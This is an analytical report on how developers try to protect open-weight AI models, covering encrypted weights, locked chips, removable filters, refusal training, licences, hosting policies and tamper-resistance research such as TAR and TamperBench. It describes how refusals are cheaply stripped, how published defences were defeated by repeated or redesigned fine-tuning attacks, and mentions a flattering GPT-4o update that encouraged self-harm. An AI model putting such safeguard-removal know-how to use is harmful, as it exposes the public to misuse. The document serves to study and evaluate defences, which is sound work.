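The study describes what developers were doing around 2020, when many used ordinary encryption and left the key accessible to the app. In 2024 Pengcheng Ren and colleagues published DeMistify, an automated tool for extracting and reusing the models in apps. It worked on 1,250 of the 1,511 popular apps they tried, or about 83%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their figures don't show a trend. The figures are better evidence of what happens when each developer decides how to protect a model than of how well a determined developer could protect one, since many of these models may not have been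 worth much effort.

### Releasing only encrypted weights

Shevlane lists several research methods that train a model to perform well only when it receives a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. Weights protected this way are also harder to fine-tune. He also mentions expiring licence keys, which could let a developer withdraw a model it regretted releasing, although he expects them to be less secure than controls on a hosted model.

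A developer that kept the keys could see which machines requested a key and could refuse them. It would also have to run a key server for as long as anyone used the model, and the model might stop working everywhere if the company closed. Storing the key permanently in each chip would avoid these problems, but the developer could no longer revoke it. In both cases the developer would depend on the chip maker's signing key, which is used to certify every genuine chip. Anyone who stole that key, or a government that demanded it, could undermine every model that relied on it.

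Many existing machines could not run such a model. Nvidia first included confidential computing in its H100 data-centre chips. Its earlier data-centre chips lack it, as do the gaming cards many people use to run open models. A developer would have to exclude these users or defeat the purpose by publishing an unprotected version for them.

Even very strong protection has to hold on every machine that receives the key, because a single recipient who extracts the weights can publish them for everyone. If each of n recipients independently has a chance f of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula that gives the chance of meeting a cheater in an online game. With f at one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 recipients and above 99.99% for 100,000.

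The comparison with the Xbox One also fails here. A copied Xbox game still needs a modified console to run, at least until there is a good emulator, a program that imitates the console on other hardware. Extracted weights are an ordinary file that runs on any powerful enough computer. The first attacker might have to put in as much effort as Gaasedelen did, but everyone else would need only a download. A chip as strong as the Xbox's would therefore raise C but leave c close to zero, as with a film disc.

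Encrypting weights makes more sense when the model goes to a small number of known customers. A bank or a government department might run a model in its own guarded data centre, under a contract that allows inspections. Few people could access the machines, and the developer would know whom to sue. In a wider release, encryption might still give defenders some time.

### Chips that refuse unapproved models

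A different approach puts the restriction in the chip and leaves the model as an ordinary file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for hardware controls as an alternative to keeping weights secret. Chips would attest to what they were doing and log training runs, and workloads without attestation would get only limited computing power. Gomes wants an international institution to oversee this, in a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under stricter proposals, an AI chip would not load any model without a safety certificate, much as a web browser warns about a site without a valid certificate.

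Gomes's case rests partly on fairness. Most countries can't train advanced models, and a study he cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips. Downloadable models give everyone else something they can run and adapt themselves. If rich countries simply restrict these models, he argues, people will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

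That example also counts against hardware controls, because locked chips would give people a reason to smuggle unlocked ones. Many of the users Gomes wants to help are running small models on conventional servers, which the new controls would either miss or shut out. He acknowledges the problem of older hardware, the difficulty of attestation on a large scale, and the risk to civil liberties.

Older chips could remain a problem for years. If 10 million unlocked chips are in use when the rule begins and 15% of them wear out each year, the number left after five years is

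10 million × 0.85^5 ≈ 4.4 million.

These figures are invented, but a few such chips can run quite a large model. The rule would restrict training a new model more than running one, because training takes thousands of chips working together.

It would also be hard for a chip to recognize an unapproved model. A list of approved hashes would reject every fine-tuned version, including the law firm's contract model, and a list of forbidden hashes would miss any copy with a single changed weight. The chip only performs long series of multiplications and additions, much like those in a weather forecast, so software would have to identify the computation as a model. If the check were in that software, the owner could replace it, and the control would be advisory again.

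Somebody would also have to decide which models deserve a certificate, and there is no reliable test for whether a model is safe. Nvidia and its competitors would have little commercial reason to sell chips that do less, so governments would probably have to require them. An authority that approves models could use that power to block a rival country's products or software it disliked politically. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would reduce these problems but would require an agreed measure of capability.

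A model locked to approved chips would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Gomes himself stresses that people can run and adapt open weights without continuing to depend on a central provider. People could download a locked model, but they would need the key holder's permission to run it and probably to fine-tune it. Outside researchers could not examine its weights. Customers could still keep their data on their own premises.

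## Removable filters and trained refusals in released models

Developers of open-weight models have mostly published files that run on any suitable computer, without approved chips or secret keys. Some supply a filter to run beside the model, and most rely on refusals trained into the weights. People have now used both long enough to show how well they work on machines the developer doesn't control.

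### A filter beside the model

The safeguard most like a browser check is a filter that comes as a separate program. In August 2022 Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The model took up a few gigabytes and needed about seven gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs had. The software package included the Safety Classifier, a second AI program that was on by default and that checked the model's pictures and removed some of them.

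The classifier ran on the user's computer, like the lamp shop's script, but Stability AI never received the pictures, so it couldn't check them again. That same month, Mind Matters (2022) pointed out that users could disable the classifier.

Stability AI acknowledged that users could readily adjust the settings, and it described the classifier as removing pictures the user might not want. A filter that users can turn off is adequate for that purpose. A school that offers a picture generator to its pupils, for example, wants the filter and will leave it on. But the filter doesn't protect a woman whose photograph somebody else turns into a fake nude, because she isn't running the software.

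Later filters have the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that on open-weight models they "can be trivially disabled". Publishing a filter still helps a firm that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers, because the filter runs on the firm's server, where customers can't disable it.

### Refusals inside the weights

Users can't delete a trained refusal the way they can delete a filter, because the weights that produce the refusal also help the model with tasks like writing letters and translating recipes. They can still change those weights without understanding them, and judge the result by asking the model questions.

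Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that users can even weaken refusals by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. A law firm that trains a model on its contracts could therefore make it refuse less often without wanting or noticing the change. A price check on a web page is different, because a shopper doesn't disable it by enlarging the text.

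Toh and Jain conclude that a developer's safety tests are weak evidence of how altered copies behave. If a developer reports that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, that figure applies to the file it published and may be quite wrong for a copy that someone has since trained further.

### The cost of removing refusals

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing, as Toh and Jain recount. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

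The $200 covered computing but not the researchers' time and knowledge, which were probably worth much more. Programmers have since written software that automates most of the process. In May 2026 the Financial Times tried one such tool during an investigation with Alice, an AI security company. The tool removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit-card details.

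The two results don't show a steady fall in cost, because the models and methods differed. A proper comparison would put many models through the same attacks, as the TamperBench tests do. The newspaper's test showed only that the altered models answered, not that their answers were correct, and removing refusals doesn't give a model new abilities. Alice's business is AI safety testing, so it benefits from public concern. But Google didn't dispute the findings in its reply, and called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

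Altering a hosted model can also be cheap if its provider sells fine-tuning. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to produce a version of ChatGPT without safeguards. But that version stayed on OpenAI's machines, so the company could look for it, switch it off and screen later training requests.

### Altered copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one particular method, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). The developer of a removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and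 that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the total.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July. That figure covers models under several labels, so it doesn't prove that the number had grown since May.

None of these numbers measures how many people use altered models. One person may try ten versions or download the same one several times, and a company's computers may fetch a fresh copy whenever they start, but a single download can also supply a whole forum. Counts of models have a similar problem, because many of the files are versions of the same few originals. Altered models are also a small part of what people share. If a site hosts two million models, 6,000 is 0.3%. Some of the rise since 2024 may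 reflect the site's growth.

The numbers also don't measure harm, and the evidence about how people use downloaded models is mostly anecdotal. NPR found users on X who claimed to have made pornography with altered models. It also reported that a member of a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" one. Other users have good reasons to want such models. Security researchers need to imitate attackers, and a scientist at an American counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use the models to simulate attacks.

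Researchers can study requests more easily when they pass through a server. In 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics put a decoy image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 requests in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 73% were sexual, although the tool wasn't labelled as meant for adult content, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. These percentages come from one online tool, so they can't be used to estimate how people use downloaded language models, but the requests show that some users would cause serious harm if a tool let them.

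The spread of altered copies fits the prediction for a shared break. By the film-disc formula, C/N + c, an alteration that cost $200 and reached 3,700 people would cost about five cents per person, plus the effort of downloading it. New releases haven't restored the protection for long. The tool's author said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By comparison, some of the new key blocks issued by the licensing body for high-definition discs worked for about six months.

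But sharing altered copies matters less for models than it did for films, because altering a model now takes so little work. DVD owners had to wait for somebody with unusual skill to defeat the encryption. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing a model's refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. That can't be true of the largest models, which need far more powerful computers. For smaller models, using a copy that someone else has altered saves a few minutes' work.

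### Users who keep the refusals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users won't have the "skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated people with malicious aims as the greater concern. The point about skill has weakened since the report appeared in February 2026. Automatic tools require little skill, and downloading an altered copy takes hardly any more skill than downloading the original.

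The point about incentive is stronger. People who use a model to translate letters or write programs may seldom see a refusal. A bank that builds a chatbot for its customers doesn't want it to discuss explosives, so it has its own reason to keep the safety training. Refusals may also stop someone who acts on impulse and wouldn't look for another model. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism scientist NPR interviewed, was disturbed by altered models that cheerfully encouraged violent plans. He worried about their effect on isolated people, who might get a refusal from the original model.

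Unnecessary refusals give people with harmless requests, such as novelists and security engineers, a reason to look for an altered copy. A model that refuses less often might reduce demand for removal tools, much as developer mode probably reduced demand for attacks on the Xbox One, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone. The creator of the tool in the Financial Times report objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and he told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power.

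### Licence terms

Developers also attach licences that forbid harmful uses. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence. When an American government agency asked in 2024 whether open models might make areas such as health care and housing less fair, Meta cited its list of banned uses for Llama 2 in its reply.

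Henderson and Lemley, who teach computer science and law, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms. A software licence usually works because copying a copyrighted program without permission is illegal, and the licence grants permission on certain conditions. But an automated process produces a model's weights, and American copyright requires a human author. Weights are also instructions for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. If the developer has no copyright, a user who ignores the licence's conditions hasn't infringed anything.

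The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Anna accepts the licence, alters the model and posts it online, and Ben downloads her copy. The developer probably has no contract with Ben, because he never dealt with it. The developer might still sue Anna, but some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

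Henderson and Lemley also expect little help from the American ban on circumvention, because it protects copyrighted works and weights may not qualify.

Developers had hardly tested any of this by 2024, when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Meta had sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies of its Llama model taken down, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use. People were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, although its licence forbade this. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but under California's business law rather than a developer's licence.

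California's AI Transparency Act still relies on licences. Developers must require licensees to keep a model's ability to put hidden labels on its output. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the model, but a downloaded file will still work.

Henderson and Lemley's analysis is a forecast, and a court might still find that making a model involves enough human choice for copyright to apply. Other countries' laws also differ. Licence terms may influence cautious companies even if no court would enforce them. But Henderson and Lemley aren't sure that stronger licences are desirable, since developers also use their terms to forbid customers from building competing models and have used them to intimidate researchers. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. Such a law would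 apply to Ben as well as Anna, although the police would still have to find out what he had done.

### Hosting sites and governments

Websites that distribute models have more practical power than licences, because most people look for models in a few well-known places. Biddle and colleagues made a similar observation about file sharing, where search was the easiest part of the network to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the removal of models by sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but adds that motivated people can still get a model if someone has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere.

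Civitai, a site for sharing models, banned those made to depict real people after payment companies put pressure on it. Before the ban took effect, users organized to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment companies could influence Civitai because it needed their services, but they had no such influence over users who already had the files.

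Before uploading anything to Hugging Face, users must take steps to minimize the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the August 2026 text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). An earlier record from ConductAtlas shows that the site also reserved the right to moderate other material as the technology changed. By November the site had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that plenty of similar ones remained. GitHub, where people can get the removal tools, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that others could use to develop malicious software, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

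Hugging Face runs some models for people on its own servers, in a service called Spaces, and could have enforced its policy there. AI Forensics asked nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Spaces to undress an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven did so. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked the output at all, Engadget reports.

Governments have acted more against particular harms than against altered models in general. The European Union and the United Kingdom have taken steps to ban apps that undress people in photographs. The EU's new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered language models in April 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still unclear who should be held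 responsible for the harm when one person publishes a model, another alters it and a third misuses it. Toh and Jain propose that regulators decide who may use the most capable models and keep their weights off public sites, but this would not affect models already released.

Some altered models now run on servers that don't belong to the original developers. In September 2026 SC Media described a company that sells access to altered open-weight models through a web page, so customers don't need a powerful computer or any skill at changing weights. The company's co-founder says the service is meant to help security teams imitate attackers. Like any host, the company could check customers' identities and close their accounts, but it had no robust identity checks when it opened.

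## Training meant to survive tampering

Ordinary safety training does little to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone has altered it. Since 2022, several research teams have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal computations. They want a law firm to still be able to fine-tune the model on its contracts, but they want fine-tuning it to help with a weapon to be slow and expensive.

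Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Practical methods can therefore at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much effort, data and computing an attacker needs.

### Self-destructing models

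In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model to work well on the tasks its developer wants but resist adaptation to a harmful one. They called this task blocking. A released model normally saves an attacker money because the developer has already done most of the training. Ideally, a blocked model would leave the attacker no better off than somebody starting from scratch. The attacker could need more computing, or many more examples, before the harmful version worked.

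*Self-Destructing Models* describes a method that simulates the attack during training and adjusts the model to resist it. The experiment used a small BERT model, a type that people mostly use to classify text. After the training, it was hard to adapt the model to identify people's gender, but it could still classify their professions. This was a long way from stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Peter Henderson, who co-wrote both this paper and the analysis of licence terms, later helped test the method's best-known successor.

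### An attack inside the training

That successor is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. (LLM stands for large language model.) They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, training it so that text about a dangerous subject produced something close to random noise in its internal calculations. An attacker can easily undo this kind of safeguard, so they added a second stage, which runs one training process inside another:

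1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.
2. The developer measures how much of the safeguard is left in the altered copy.
3. In the outer loop, the developer discards the copy and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage to the safeguard. The adjustment also has to preserve the model's performance on harmless text.

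Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times with several kinds of simulated attack. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_ret · L_ret(θ; D_ret).

The first half of this expression represents the safeguard. Here attack(θ) is the weights a simulated attacker ends up with when starting from θ, and D_TR is a collection of text about the restricted subject. L_TR is a score that is lower when the safeguard survives better, and E averages that score over the simulated attacks.

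The second half represents usefulness. D_ret is a collection of text on which the model should keep performing well, and for each passage x in it the developer computes

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖².

L_LM is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The other term measures how far the model's internal values while it reads x, written h_θ(x), are from the values h_0(x) from before the second stage. L_ret is the average of the sum of these two terms over all the passages.

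The two λs set the balance between the halves. The team weighted the safeguard four times as heavily as usefulness for biology and computer security, and three times as heavily for chemistry. The usefulness half is needed because a model full of random numbers would resist tampering perfectly but would not be worth using.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. The earlier method had tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce huge errors during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They decided instead to make the attacked copy as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy:

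H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With four possible words at 25% each, H is 2 bits. If one word has 97% and the others 1% each, H is only about 0.24 bits. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, so minimizing it pushes the attacked copy towards guessing. In the team's training runs, this eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

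### The first results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model on 3,668 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous subjects without asking for the dangerous details, and random guessing would score 25%. They then attacked the model in 26 ways for biology and 24 for chemistry and cybersecurity, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

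| Subject | Without a safeguard | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering (average) | Best other method after tampering (average) | Score on unrelated subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

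In biology, the attacks recovered about 22% of the gap between guessing and the unprotected model's score when used on TAR, compared with about 80% when used on the best of the other methods. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR did less for refusals. After tampering, requests designed to bypass refusals succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and about 62% or 64% of the time against the TAR model (the paper gives both figures). The model's conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

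All these figures come from a revised version of the paper, in which Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In the earlier version, they claimed up to 5,000. Another team tested TAR between the two versions.

### The second test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR's published model and another protected by a similar method, RepNoise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original teams had claimed their models could resist, but changed details of the tests.

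RepNoise's developers had fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order, so the test gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three main settings, the most harmful of the five results was almost the same as for a model without RepNoise.

Qi and colleagues also ran three of TAR's original biology attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

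An attacker can make several runs and keep the best result. If each run has a 20% chance of defeating the safeguard, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. A patient attacker therefore needs only a few more runs to get past a defence that stops four attacks in five, though such a defence may look strong in a published test.

Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one, and also when they slightly changed the settings.

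Changing how the questions were asked raised the score of the first published version of TAR's model, without any tampering. The model scored about 25% in the standard test, which looked at the answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or another AI model read the full replies, it scored above 45%. TAR's developers then released a second version, because biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve harmless knowledge. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

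TAR also damaged abilities that the original tests didn't cover. On a set of school math problems, the model's score fell from 74.4% to 1.5% in the first version and 4.8% in the second. A company would have little use for such a model, even if it resisted tampering well. Both versions also answered more harmful requests in general than the original Llama 3 did. On one set, the share answered rose from 22.2% to 58.3% in the first version and 32.2% in the second, perhaps because the new training had weakened the original model's refusals.

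### Hidden knowledge and hidden failures

The results also cast doubt on whether these methods remove knowledge from a model, as the name researchers often give them, "unlearning", implies. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has lost some knowledge, training on unrelated text should not bring it back. By that test, TAR and RepNoise probably left the knowledge in place. TAR's model largely recovered its biology score after training on text that its developers had meant it to retain, and RepNoise's model began answering harmful questions again after training on just 100 harmless examples.

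Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that an attack damages the model before recovering anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the earlier method and changed L_TR to avoid it. Understanding the mechanism allowed Qi and colleagues to design an attack that consistently defeated TAR.

They also criticized the use of averages. In the original tests, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on one approach with the same data, and the two most effective attacks made up only 2/28 of the average. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 30% and two raise it to 65%. The average is (26 × 30% + 2 × 65%)/28 = 32.5%, which makes the defense look successful, but an attacker who knows about the two stronger attacks gets 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the two weak spots themselves, but gave them little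 emphasis in their claims.

Both teams had published their protected models, so outsiders could test them. As with ciphers, outside attacks made the flaws clear. In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five members of the second team for discussions.

### What a claim of strength should include

Security engineers usually describe a protection's strength by the money, time or tools a particular attacker would need to defeat it. Microsoft, for example, aimed to make hacking an Xbox One cost more than buying ten games. Qi and colleagues use safes as an example. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can compare that time with how long a guard takes to arrive, and they understand that the rating doesn't guarantee the safe can't be opened.

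They want developers to make similarly limited claims about models. A developer should say which kinds of tampering a safeguard is meant to resist, then test it thoroughly against attacks of those kinds, including some designed specifically to defeat it. They also recommend repeating each test with different random choices and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Developers also need more than one measure of safety and a broad check for damage to the model's usefulness.

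A safeguard can be valuable even if it only prevents accidents, such as the law firm weakening the model's refusals by training it on contracts. But a developer who can show only this much should not say that the model resists terrorists.

### TamperBench

Another team, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), published *TAMPERBENCH*, a standard set of tests that follows much of this advice. They wanted to compare defences whose developers had all used different attacks and scores. They cite Casper and colleagues' observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

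They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, most of which had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning that might weaken safeguards by accident, six were malicious fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal calculations while it ran. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, for a total of 7,560 trials.

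They scored harm from 0 to 1 with a measure called StrongREJECT, which gives a reply to a harmful request a higher score if it complies and is specific and convincing. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's score by no more than a tenth. A model that scored 50% before the attack, for example, had to score at least 45% afterwards. Without this limit, some attacks made the model much less capable. One Qwen model's usefulness score dropped from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state may agree to help with a crime without being able to give much help.

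All 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 under the worst attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Size didn't appear to help, since models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.93 in a few preliminary tests.

Of the five defended models, only two showed any improvement:

- TAR reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but its model got only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions right before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Part of the drop, eight percentage points, came from answers in the wrong format.
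- CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless requests apart, reduced the average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious tampering it made almost no difference.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harm caused by malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

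The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps of fine-tuning and data that was only 2% harmful. After the team tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score for one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model the improvement was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.41. This would help a firm whose training data contained a few bad examples, but someone who wants a harmful model can train on a larger share of harmful data.

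TamperBench tested defences that make a model refuse, so it didn't repeat the tests of restricted biology knowledge in which TAR had first done well. A reply can also get a high harm score by being convincing but wrong. That possibility gives little reason to trust the defences, though, because the usefulness limit means that the tampered models kept most of their general ability.

### A first break that costs 100 times more

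If a future method made tampering 100 times more expensive, the cost of the first break, C, would rise from the $200 spent on Llama 2-Chat 70B to $20,000.

The higher cost of the first break makes little difference to somebody who downloads an altered copy. Spread over 3,700 downloads, that cost rises from about five cents to about $5.40 per person, and most users don't pay any of it. They only have to find and download the file, and that effort, c, hasn't changed.

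Suppose a man with $5,000 wants help with a rare poison. Nobody else has needed that help, so no altered copy provides it and he has to make the first break himself. The hundredfold increase in cost, from $200 to $20,000, makes the break more than he can afford and may be enough to stop him.

Whether a safeguard stops someone who downloads an altered model to ask about a poison depends on the safeguard's design. If one break removes every restriction, a copy that somebody made to write violent novels will also answer questions about the poison. The download is useless to him only if the knowledge he wants has a separate safeguard that remains in the popular altered copies. TAR's attempt to restrict particular subjects, such as biology, is promising because few people who want a model without refusals are interested in pathogens, so most have little reason to remove that restriction.

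He may also have alternatives. If T is the cost of tampering with this model, A the cost of getting the same help from another model or a human expert, and S the cost of training a model from scratch, he has to pay only

min(T, A, S).

Raising T to $20,000 achieves nothing if the attacker can get help from another model for $300. Tamirisa and colleagues set a similar upper limit. They don't try to resist an attacker who can spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because that attacker could train an unprotected model instead.

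The higher price also wouldn't stop a well-funded group, for which $20,000 is a small expense. Someone might also pay it to prove a point, as Johansen did with DVD encryption, and then publish the result. The man with $5,000 would then only need to download it. The safeguard protects against him only as long as everyone who can break it either doesn't want to or keeps the result private.

### Relying on it

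Making tampering more expensive is still worthwhile, because some attackers act alone and have little money. Qi and colleagues accept that existing methods may raise costs for some attackers and that researchers may be able to improve these methods. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that training can make at least some attacks fail, which many people had doubted.

But in the 2025 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues caution "against over-reliance on such methods in their current state". TamperBench, which covers more models and attacks, supports that judgement. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, also calls the technical protections for open-weight models immature. It reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge.

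Overconfidence is especially harmful here because a developer can't undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that developers could be legally liable if they fail to take reasonable care against foreseeable misuse, and that tamper resistance is one way to take such care. But an exaggerated claim of tamper resistance could persuade a company or a regulator that a dangerous model is safe to publish. On the present evidence, a developer should judge a release by what the model could do once someone has removed the safeguard.

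## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If users can undo whatever a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can try data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training text so that the model never learns it. A model that has never read about growing a dangerous virus can't explain how to do it from memory, even after somebody removes its refusals. Koster's herbs and *Valorant*'s hidden opponents relied on the same principle, since an altered client can't reveal information it never received.

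### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to help with a particular virus. The developer could train the model on everything, including papers about the virus, and then teach it to refuse questions on the subject. It could instead follow the same initial training with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the knowledge. Or it could take the papers out before training starts. All three models might fail to give a useful answer in an ordinary test, but differences appear when somebody trains them again.

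RMU, a widely used unlearning method, trains a model so that text about the forbidden subject produces random values in its internal calculations, while other text produces nearly the same values as before. The knowledge often comes back. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models that had unlearned biosecurity material regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. The wording of the fine-tuning text can matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on questions in the same format about different names restored the missing answers, but training on the same names in a different format did not.

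*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Training a finished model may mostly add shallow mechanisms that suppress certain responses in certain contexts. If so, the knowledge is still in the weights, and an attacker only has to disable the suppression.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares the two approaches. A model that had unlearned a subject with RMU caught up with an unfiltered model within 50 steps of fine-tuning. A strictly filtered model took 350 steps, because it had to learn the subject instead of recovering it.

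Some newer unlearning methods seem to last longer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a model that had unlearned five topics and was then retrained on two of them. The model answered only 5% of questions on the other three after 200 steps of retraining, and 15% after 1,000. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that a different way of adjusting the weights reduced relearning for every unlearning method tested. But these experiments gave the attacker only part of the missing material, and TAR also looked strong until another team attacked it.

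### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They used the full text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The team wanted to remove biology that might help somebody make a weapon. It had another AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training text and kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of documents. The team could then use a small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as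 much computing as training the model.

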